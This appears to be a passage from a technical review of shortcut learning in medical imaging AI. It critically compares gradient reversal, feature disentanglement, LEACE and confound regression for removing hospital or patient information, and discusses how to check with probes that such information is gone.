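The networks' uncertainty about the lesions rose from about 0.06 at zero weight to about 0.5 at strongly negative weights. So the stain loss was affecting the trunk, but the rise doesn't show that the loss removed the stain.

Daouk and colleagues also measured a different outcome, tracking lesion scores over all stains together, whereas the original method of Brown and colleagues tracked how mistakes varied with age. In the original effusion data, encoding more about age than usual made no noticeable difference to overall performance, so the overall score alone would not have revealed the shortcut. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness did.

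Two tables would make the result much easier to judge. The first would give the share of proliferative lesions for each stain. That share is 19.7% over the whole dataset. If it is close to that for all four stains, the stain can't help predict the lesion, so there is no shortcut to find. The second would give the lesion head's sensitivity and specificity for each stain over the sweep.

The researchers split the data by slide, which could also have kept the scores flat. A biopsy often produces several slides with different stains. If slides from one patient were in both the training and test sets, the networks could have recognised the tissue whatever the weight of the stain loss. The paper doesn't test for this, or for whether the networks use information about the hospital.

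### Encoding and performance at new sites

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, six training methods and four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), then fitted probes for those attributes. Some of the training methods, including gradient reversal, were designed to suppress the attributes.

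Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data and found that those whose features encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that equally strong encoding could come with very different amounts of unfairness, because Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on datasets with different links between age and disease. If the training data link an attribute to the diagnosis, networks that encode the attribute more strongly may also use it more. The correlations Yang and colleagues found could also arise because some training settings affect both encoding and fairness.

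They then tested the networks on chest X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher overall AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on these X-rays, but fairness transferred much less reliably. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap at the other hospitals, and three had only a weak positive correlation. A developer who closes the gap between the training hospitals therefore can't assume that it will stay closed at a new hospital.

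*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compares ways to choose a network when only the home data are available. Among networks with an acceptable AUC, those that encoded the least about an attribute had smaller gaps at new sites than those with the smallest gap at home, on average across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

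The reported p-value for this comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, is misleading. The named test can't give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ for two sets of 42 results. The calculation probably counted the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. The finding may still be correct, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

The study also can't show whether encoding the source harms performance at new hospitals. All the MIMIC-CXR images come from one hospital in Boston, so a network trained on them can't learn to link differences between hospitals to the diagnosis. Testing for a source shortcut would require training on images from several hospitals, varying how much the features encode about the source, and measuring the AUC at a hospital left out of training. If that AUC rises as the features encode less about the source, suppressing the source has helped the network diagnose patients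 at a new hospital.

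## Removing source and identity information, and checking that it is gone

Removing patient or source information from a network's features helps only if the clinical head uses that information and doing so causes harm where doctors will apply the model. There are often simpler repairs. If patient overlap inflates the test score, the developer should fix the split rather than change the model. If prevalence differs between hospitals, the developer can sample the training images so that the disease is equally common in each one, and knowing the source then no longer helps predict the disease.

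In some datasets, all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. Features that don't reveal the hospital then can't reveal the diagnosis either.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured how strong the link between a cue and a label has to be before removing the cue helps. In one experiment, they trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 while line thickness predicted the label, then reversed that link in the test set. When up to 85% of the thick digits were 5–9, no method did much better than ordinary training. At 95%, most methods raised the AUC by about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best raised it by 25 to 30. The threshold will differ for medical images, but a mild difference in prevalence is a weak reason to try removing the cue.

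### Reversed heads on new patients and across hospitals

Gradient reversal on a patient head is easiest when each patient has examples with different labels, because identity then doesn't determine the label. In seizure detection, a patient's EEG has stretches with and without seizures, and in sleep staging, each sleeper passes through several stages.

*Efficient and generalizable cross-patient epileptic seizure detection through a spiking neural network* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares many seizure detectors on patients absent from the training data. It includes two versions of one detector. The second version adds synthetic seizure recordings to the training data and an adversarial patient head to the network, and the head trains in alternation with the rest of the network.

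| Dataset and length of each EEG segment | New patients | AUC, original → with both additions | Sensitivity, original → with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, 2 seconds | 9 | 0.796 → 0.882 | 43.3% → 61.3% |
| CHB-MIT, 5 seconds | 1 | 0.962 → 0.976 | 42.7% → 99.7% |
| PKU1st, 2 seconds | 9 | 0.766 → 0.729 | 30.6% → 56.9% |
| PKU1st, 5 seconds | 1 | 0.628 → 0.866 | 2.9% → 83.5% |

These results don't separate the effect of the patient head from that of the synthetic recordings. Extra seizure examples alone would make a detector more likely to report a seizure, which may be why sensitivity rose in every row. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it fell in one of the two comparisons with nine new patients. The rows with a single new patient are poor evidence about patients in general.

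Li, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *MFST-GCN*, added a reversed subject head to a network that classifies sleep stages. On their smaller dataset, they trained on nine people, tested on the tenth and repeated this for each person. Varying the weight of the head's loss from 0.1 to 1.0 changed the scores by about one percentage point, with the best F1, 0.835, at 0.4. They take this as support for adversarial training, but the sweep doesn't include a weight of zero, and their ablation study tests three other parts of the network. The paper also reports the best score in the sweep as its main result for this dataset, so choosing the weight this way may have slightly inflated that result.

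Their formula for the training objective raises a further doubt. It subtracts the subject head's loss from the total and also passes the head's gradient through a reversal layer. Taken literally, the two sign changes cancel for the trunk, which would then learn to encode the subject. This may only be a notation error. Training a new subject probe on the finished trunk would show whether it encodes the subject.

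The cleanest of the three comparisons is in *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules*. Qasrawi, AbuGhoush and colleagues (2026) trained the same network with and without a reversed hospital head, using CT scans from three hospitals in Palestine. They raised the reversal strength gradually over the first half of training so that the clinical head could learn something before the opposing gradient reached full strength. With the hospital head, the AUC for telling malignant nodules from normal lungs rose from 0.972 to 0.987, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08 after correction for multiple tests).

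The average AUC within hospitals rose more, from 0.965 to 0.994. One would hope for this pattern if the head had suppressed a source shortcut, but the smallest hospital supplied only 34 patients for this task. The shortcut was also weak, since ranking the patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.62. All three hospitals supplied training data, and Qasrawi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how the model would perform at a new hospital.

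### Splitting the features

Disentanglement keeps the unwanted information but tries to confine it to its own part of the feature vector. Müller and Berens split the trunk's output into z₁, which goes to the clinical head, and z₂, which goes to a head for the unwanted attribute. Both heads train normally, and an extra term penalises dependence between the two parts:

loss = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 + λ D(z₁, z₂)

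Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two heads, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D measures dependence. The study compared three versions of D with a reversed head and with rebalancing, which shows the network rare combinations of diagnosis and attribute more often.

The medical tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute, and to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the attribute. The attribute matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on test images in which that link was reversed, and the accuracy of a new probe that predicts the attribute from the features used for diagnosis. The probe predicts the most common attribute value among the 30 most similar images, and chance accuracy is 50%.

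| Method | Lung fluid: AUC | Sex: probe accuracy | Drusen: AUC | Filter: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Reversed head | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Reversed head and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
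| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone, which needs no extra head or new loss, came within a point of the best methods. Scores varied by more than that between training runs, by three to five points. The probe could still predict the patient's sex correctly two times out of three, so a network can stop relying on an attribute that its features still contain.

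Maximum mean discrepancy is a poor choice of D because it compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂, so it is zero when z₂ is an exact copy of z₁, even though the two are then completely dependent. The filter could still be predicted almost perfectly from the clinical features, yet the AUC for drusen was 0.93.

The trunk in this benchmark outputs only four numbers, two for each part. It is presumably easier to keep an attribute out of two numbers than out of a thousand. A hospital also leaves many different traces in an image, not just one like the artificial filter.

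### Why a reversed head at chance proves little

A gradient-reversal head may be too simple to detect the source or identity information that remains, so its accuracy can end at chance even if its training keeps up with changes in the trunk.

Suppose two features, u and v, are each either +1 or −1. They always have the same sign in images from one hospital and opposite signs in images from another. Neither feature is informative on its own, so a linear head minimizes cross-entropy by giving each hospital a probability of 50% for every image. The head's weights are then zero, no gradient from it reaches the trunk, and training stops changing the source information. A head with one hidden layer could still identify the hospital every time.

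In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders against a head that was trained to predict attributes of the text's author, such as gender. The head's accuracy ended up near chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished encoder's output still predicted the attributes well above chance.

In the medical benchmark of Müller and Berens, a nearest-neighbour probe could still predict the patient's sex with 69% accuracy and the image filter with 76% after training with a reversed head. The heads were linear, so training did not penalise the trunk for keeping patterns that only a more flexible probe can detect.

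To check that the information is gone, the developer should freeze the trunk when training ends and fit several kinds of new probe, since each kind easily detects different patterns. These could include a linear head, a head with a small hidden layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a set of decision trees. The developer should test them on patients who played no part in the removal. For comparison, the same probes should be fitted to a model trained without removal. The developer should also plant a cue to test whether the probes could have found anything.

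### What independence costs

Before reading the new scores, the developer has to decide how low they should be. In the constructed example, a dataset probe could score no higher than 33.3% on features that are completely independent of the source. But predictions made from those features would also be independent of the source, so every dataset would receive the same share of positive predictions.

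Call that share q. In a dataset with prevalence p, even a classifier that knows every true diagnosis must then get at least |p − q| of the images wrong. Over the three datasets, its average error is

(|0.1 − q| + |0.5 − q| + |0.9 − q|) / 3

The error rate is smallest at q = 0.5, where it equals (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 3, or 26.7%. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 73.3%. A model that uses only the source scores 76.7%, so complete independence from the source can give lower accuracy than the shortcut alone. At 73.3% accuracy, the classifier labels 1,600 healthy images in A as diseased and misses 1,600 of the 3,600 diseased images in C.

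The cap on accuracy is even lower for patient identity. If each patient has a single diagnosis and every patient must receive the same share of positive predictions, accuracy in the constructed example can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Requiring independence only within each diagnosis does not cap accuracy in this way. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it gives the same prediction to all patients with the same diagnosis, whichever of the three datasets they come from. Someone could still use those predictions to name the dataset correctly 60% of the time, which is the label-only baseline. The right target for a dataset probe after removal is therefore chance within each diagnosis. A score of 33.3% over all patients would mean that the removal had also destroyed information about the disease.

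To train for this target with gradient reversal, a developer can use a separate dataset head for each diagnosis, or give a single head the true diagnosis as an extra input. The diagnosis is needed only during training. This training can still reduce the accuracy of an imperfect classifier. For example, if the sick patients in C are more severely ill than those in A, severity helps identify the dataset among the sick, so training will push severity out of the features too.

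### Erasing directions with LEACE

Gradient reversal requires training the trunk again. Linear erasure edits the saved features with a formula instead. A widely used version is LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write in this form:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a feature vector, μ is the average feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P then keeps only the directions in which the sources' averages differ. The last steps undo the rescaling and subtract the result from x. With K sources, P covers at most K − 1 directions, so with three datasets the formula removes at most two.

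LEACE changes the features as little as possible while giving every source the same average feature vector in the data used for fitting. A linear head trained with cross-entropy on that data then can't predict the source better than one that ignores the features. The guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear heads, and it holds only approximately for new patients.

The formula doesn't use the diagnosis, so it can remove evidence of disease. In the disease-only model described earlier, average evidence of disease is higher in C, and LEACE treats that difference as source information. Because the model has only one feature, LEACE replaces every value with the overall average, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.5. Real feature vectors usually contain other signs of disease that LEACE doesn't remove.

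He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a diagnosis is associated with an attribute. The features' averages cannot be equal between attribute groups both over all patients and within each diagnosis, unless the features lose all linear information about the diagnosis. They propose a conditional version of LEACE, which removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ among patients with the same diagnosis. It needs the diagnosis only for fitting and then applies the same formula to every patient.

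They tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest drain, which appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung but in only 170 of the others. The features came from RAD-DINO. All the AUCs below are for new patients.

| What the head predicts | Original features | LEACE | Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
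| Drain, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Drain, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a linear probe for the drain scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser. The formula guarantees this score, so it isn't evidence that the erasure works on new patients. On new patients, the probe's AUC was 0.804. The diagnosis alone could give an AUC of 0.886, so this result doesn't show whether the features contained any other information about the drain. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC was 0.771, so the features still contained a lot of information about the drain that the diagnosis doesn't provide.

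The conditional version hid the drain no better than LEACE, but it lowered the linear clinical head's AUC by 0.042 instead of 0.176. Most of the drain information that could still be read was non-linear, which neither version is designed to remove. When the researchers fitted each eraser to the same features they later probed, a linear probe given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the conditional version.

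The conditional version needs enough patients with each combination of diagnosis and attribute. Here it had to estimate a direction among 768 features from about 100 images with a drain and no collapsed lung. The constructed example would present the same difficulty, with 100 healthy patients in C. The benefit of the conditional version also depends on a strong association. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, this benefit was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

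### Removal that didn't repair performance on new datasets

Removing source information doesn't guarantee that a model will work in new places. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested this on 4,167 brain MRI scans from 17 public datasets, using eight sets of frozen features, seven from neural networks and one from simple image statistics.

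The task was to identify the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Disease labels barely overlap between these datasets, but every scan has a known sequence. Linear heads predicted the sequence with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97 within a dataset. On a dataset left out of training, six of the eight sets of features scored only 0.44 to 0.55, and the best two, from the encoders 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, scored 0.72 and 0.69.

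A dataset probe could identify the source from all eight, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, so the source was an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tried four removal methods, each with a control that shouldn't help. The third column of the table covers the seven neural networks, and the last covers 3DINO, which scored 0.72 before any removal.

| Method | Control | Dataset probe after removal | 3DINO's score on new datasets (control) |
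|---|---|---|---|
| INLP: repeatedly fit a linear dataset head and remove the directions it uses | remove as many random directions | 0.67–0.91 | 0.72 (0.73) |
| LEACE | remove as many random directions | 0.03–0.26 | 0.70 (0.73) |
| CORAL: give every dataset the same averages and covariances | align to the wrong dataset | 0.11 or less | 0.66 (0.32) |
| A small network trained against a reversed dataset head | an untrained network of the same shape | 0.72–0.90 | 0.51 (0.69) |

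None of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved the score on new datasets, and seven significantly lowered it. For the neural networks, removing the source directions with INLP or LEACE was never significantly better than removing random directions.

With 16 training datasets, chance is 0.06, so a probe score of 0.03 is below chance. This is probably because the researchers fitted the erasers and tested the probes on the same datasets. If an eraser makes all the averages equal over a whole sample, any difference left in the part used to train the probe must have an opposite difference in the part used to test it.

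Luu and Tuchinov attribute the failure to datasets encoding the sequence along different directions in the features. For example, changing from one sequence to another might raise the first feature in one dataset but the second feature in another. A head trained on the first dataset would then use the wrong feature in the second. Subtracting each dataset's average doesn't help, because the directions still differ. Erasing the source makes the sequence harder to predict, because the differences between datasets include differences in how they encode the sequence. Within the training datasets, LEACE cut the sequence head's accuracy by 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for erasing random directions.

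The measurements fit this account. The more closely a new dataset's directions agreed with those of the training datasets, the better the head did on it, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Part of that correlation arises because the measure uses the new dataset's labels. A version computed from the training datasets alone still ranked the encoders, including three control versions, fairly well by their scores on new datasets (0.69). The dataset probe predicted these scores poorly by comparison. 3DINO identified the source best and also did best on new datasets.

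Sex was a partial exception. For the simple image statistics, CORAL raised the accuracy of predicting sex in new datasets from 0.51 to 0.65, and subtracting each dataset's average alone raised it to 0.61. Those features had shifted as a whole from one dataset to the next, which alignment can correct. A developer with labelled data from several sources can therefore subtract the averages first and take an improvement as a sign that alignment is worth trying.

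The sequence is much easier to see than most diseases, and with ten datasets in each comparison, the study could have missed gains of a few points. But according to Luu and Tuchinov, an earlier study by Rahbar also removed site information from brain scan features and found no significant gain at held-out sites.

### When removal adds information

Some removal methods use each patient's source label to change that patient's features, which can add source information to them. In the constructed example, the disease-only model's evidence averages 0 among healthy patients in every dataset, so it doesn't separate healthy patients in A from those in C. The average over all patients is 0.12 in A and 1.07 in C, because a larger share of C's patients are sick. After a developer subtracts each dataset's average from its patients' values, healthy patients average −0.12 in A and −1.07 in C. The feature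 previously contained no source information among patients with the same diagnosis, but it now separates the two healthy groups with an AUC of 0.75.

He and colleagues observed this kind of damage in their chest X-rays. They tried a published method that regresses each feature on the attribute and keeps the residual. Within each diagnosis, a non-linear probe's AUC for the chest drain was 0.066 to 0.142 higher with these residuals than with the original features.

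The added information can also inflate a clinical score. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, describe a model that predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from features of people's speech. Depression was a possible confounder, so they regressed it out of the features. The model's score rose, although removing a confounder should have lowered it or left it unchanged.

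The regression predicts each feature x as a + bc, where c is the person's depression score, and keeps the remainder x − a − bc. On average the remainder neither rises nor falls with c, so a linear model can't use it to recover the depression score. But each person's remainder still depends on c. Suppose x is always 0 or 1, a is 0.5 and b is 0.01. A person with a depression score of 10 gets a remainder of −0.6 or 0.4, and a person with a score of 20 gets −0.7 or 0.3, so the score can be read exactly from the decimals. A decision tree can split on such values, and if depression is more common among people with ADHD, it can use them to predict ADHD. The score is harder to recover from features with more possible values, but a flexible model can combine traces of it from many of them.

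Fitting the regression only on training patients doesn't prevent this, because the subtraction still uses each test patient's own depression score. LEACE can't add information in this way, because once fitted it takes only the features as input. CORAL and subtracting each dataset's average both carry the risk, because they treat a patient's features differently depending on the source.

Hamdan and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by shuffling the features between people before the regression. Shuffled features contain no information about the person they are assigned to, so a model that still predicts the diagnosis after the regression must be getting it from the confounder. A developer can run the same control on any removal method that needs the source label, and the clinical score should fall to chance.
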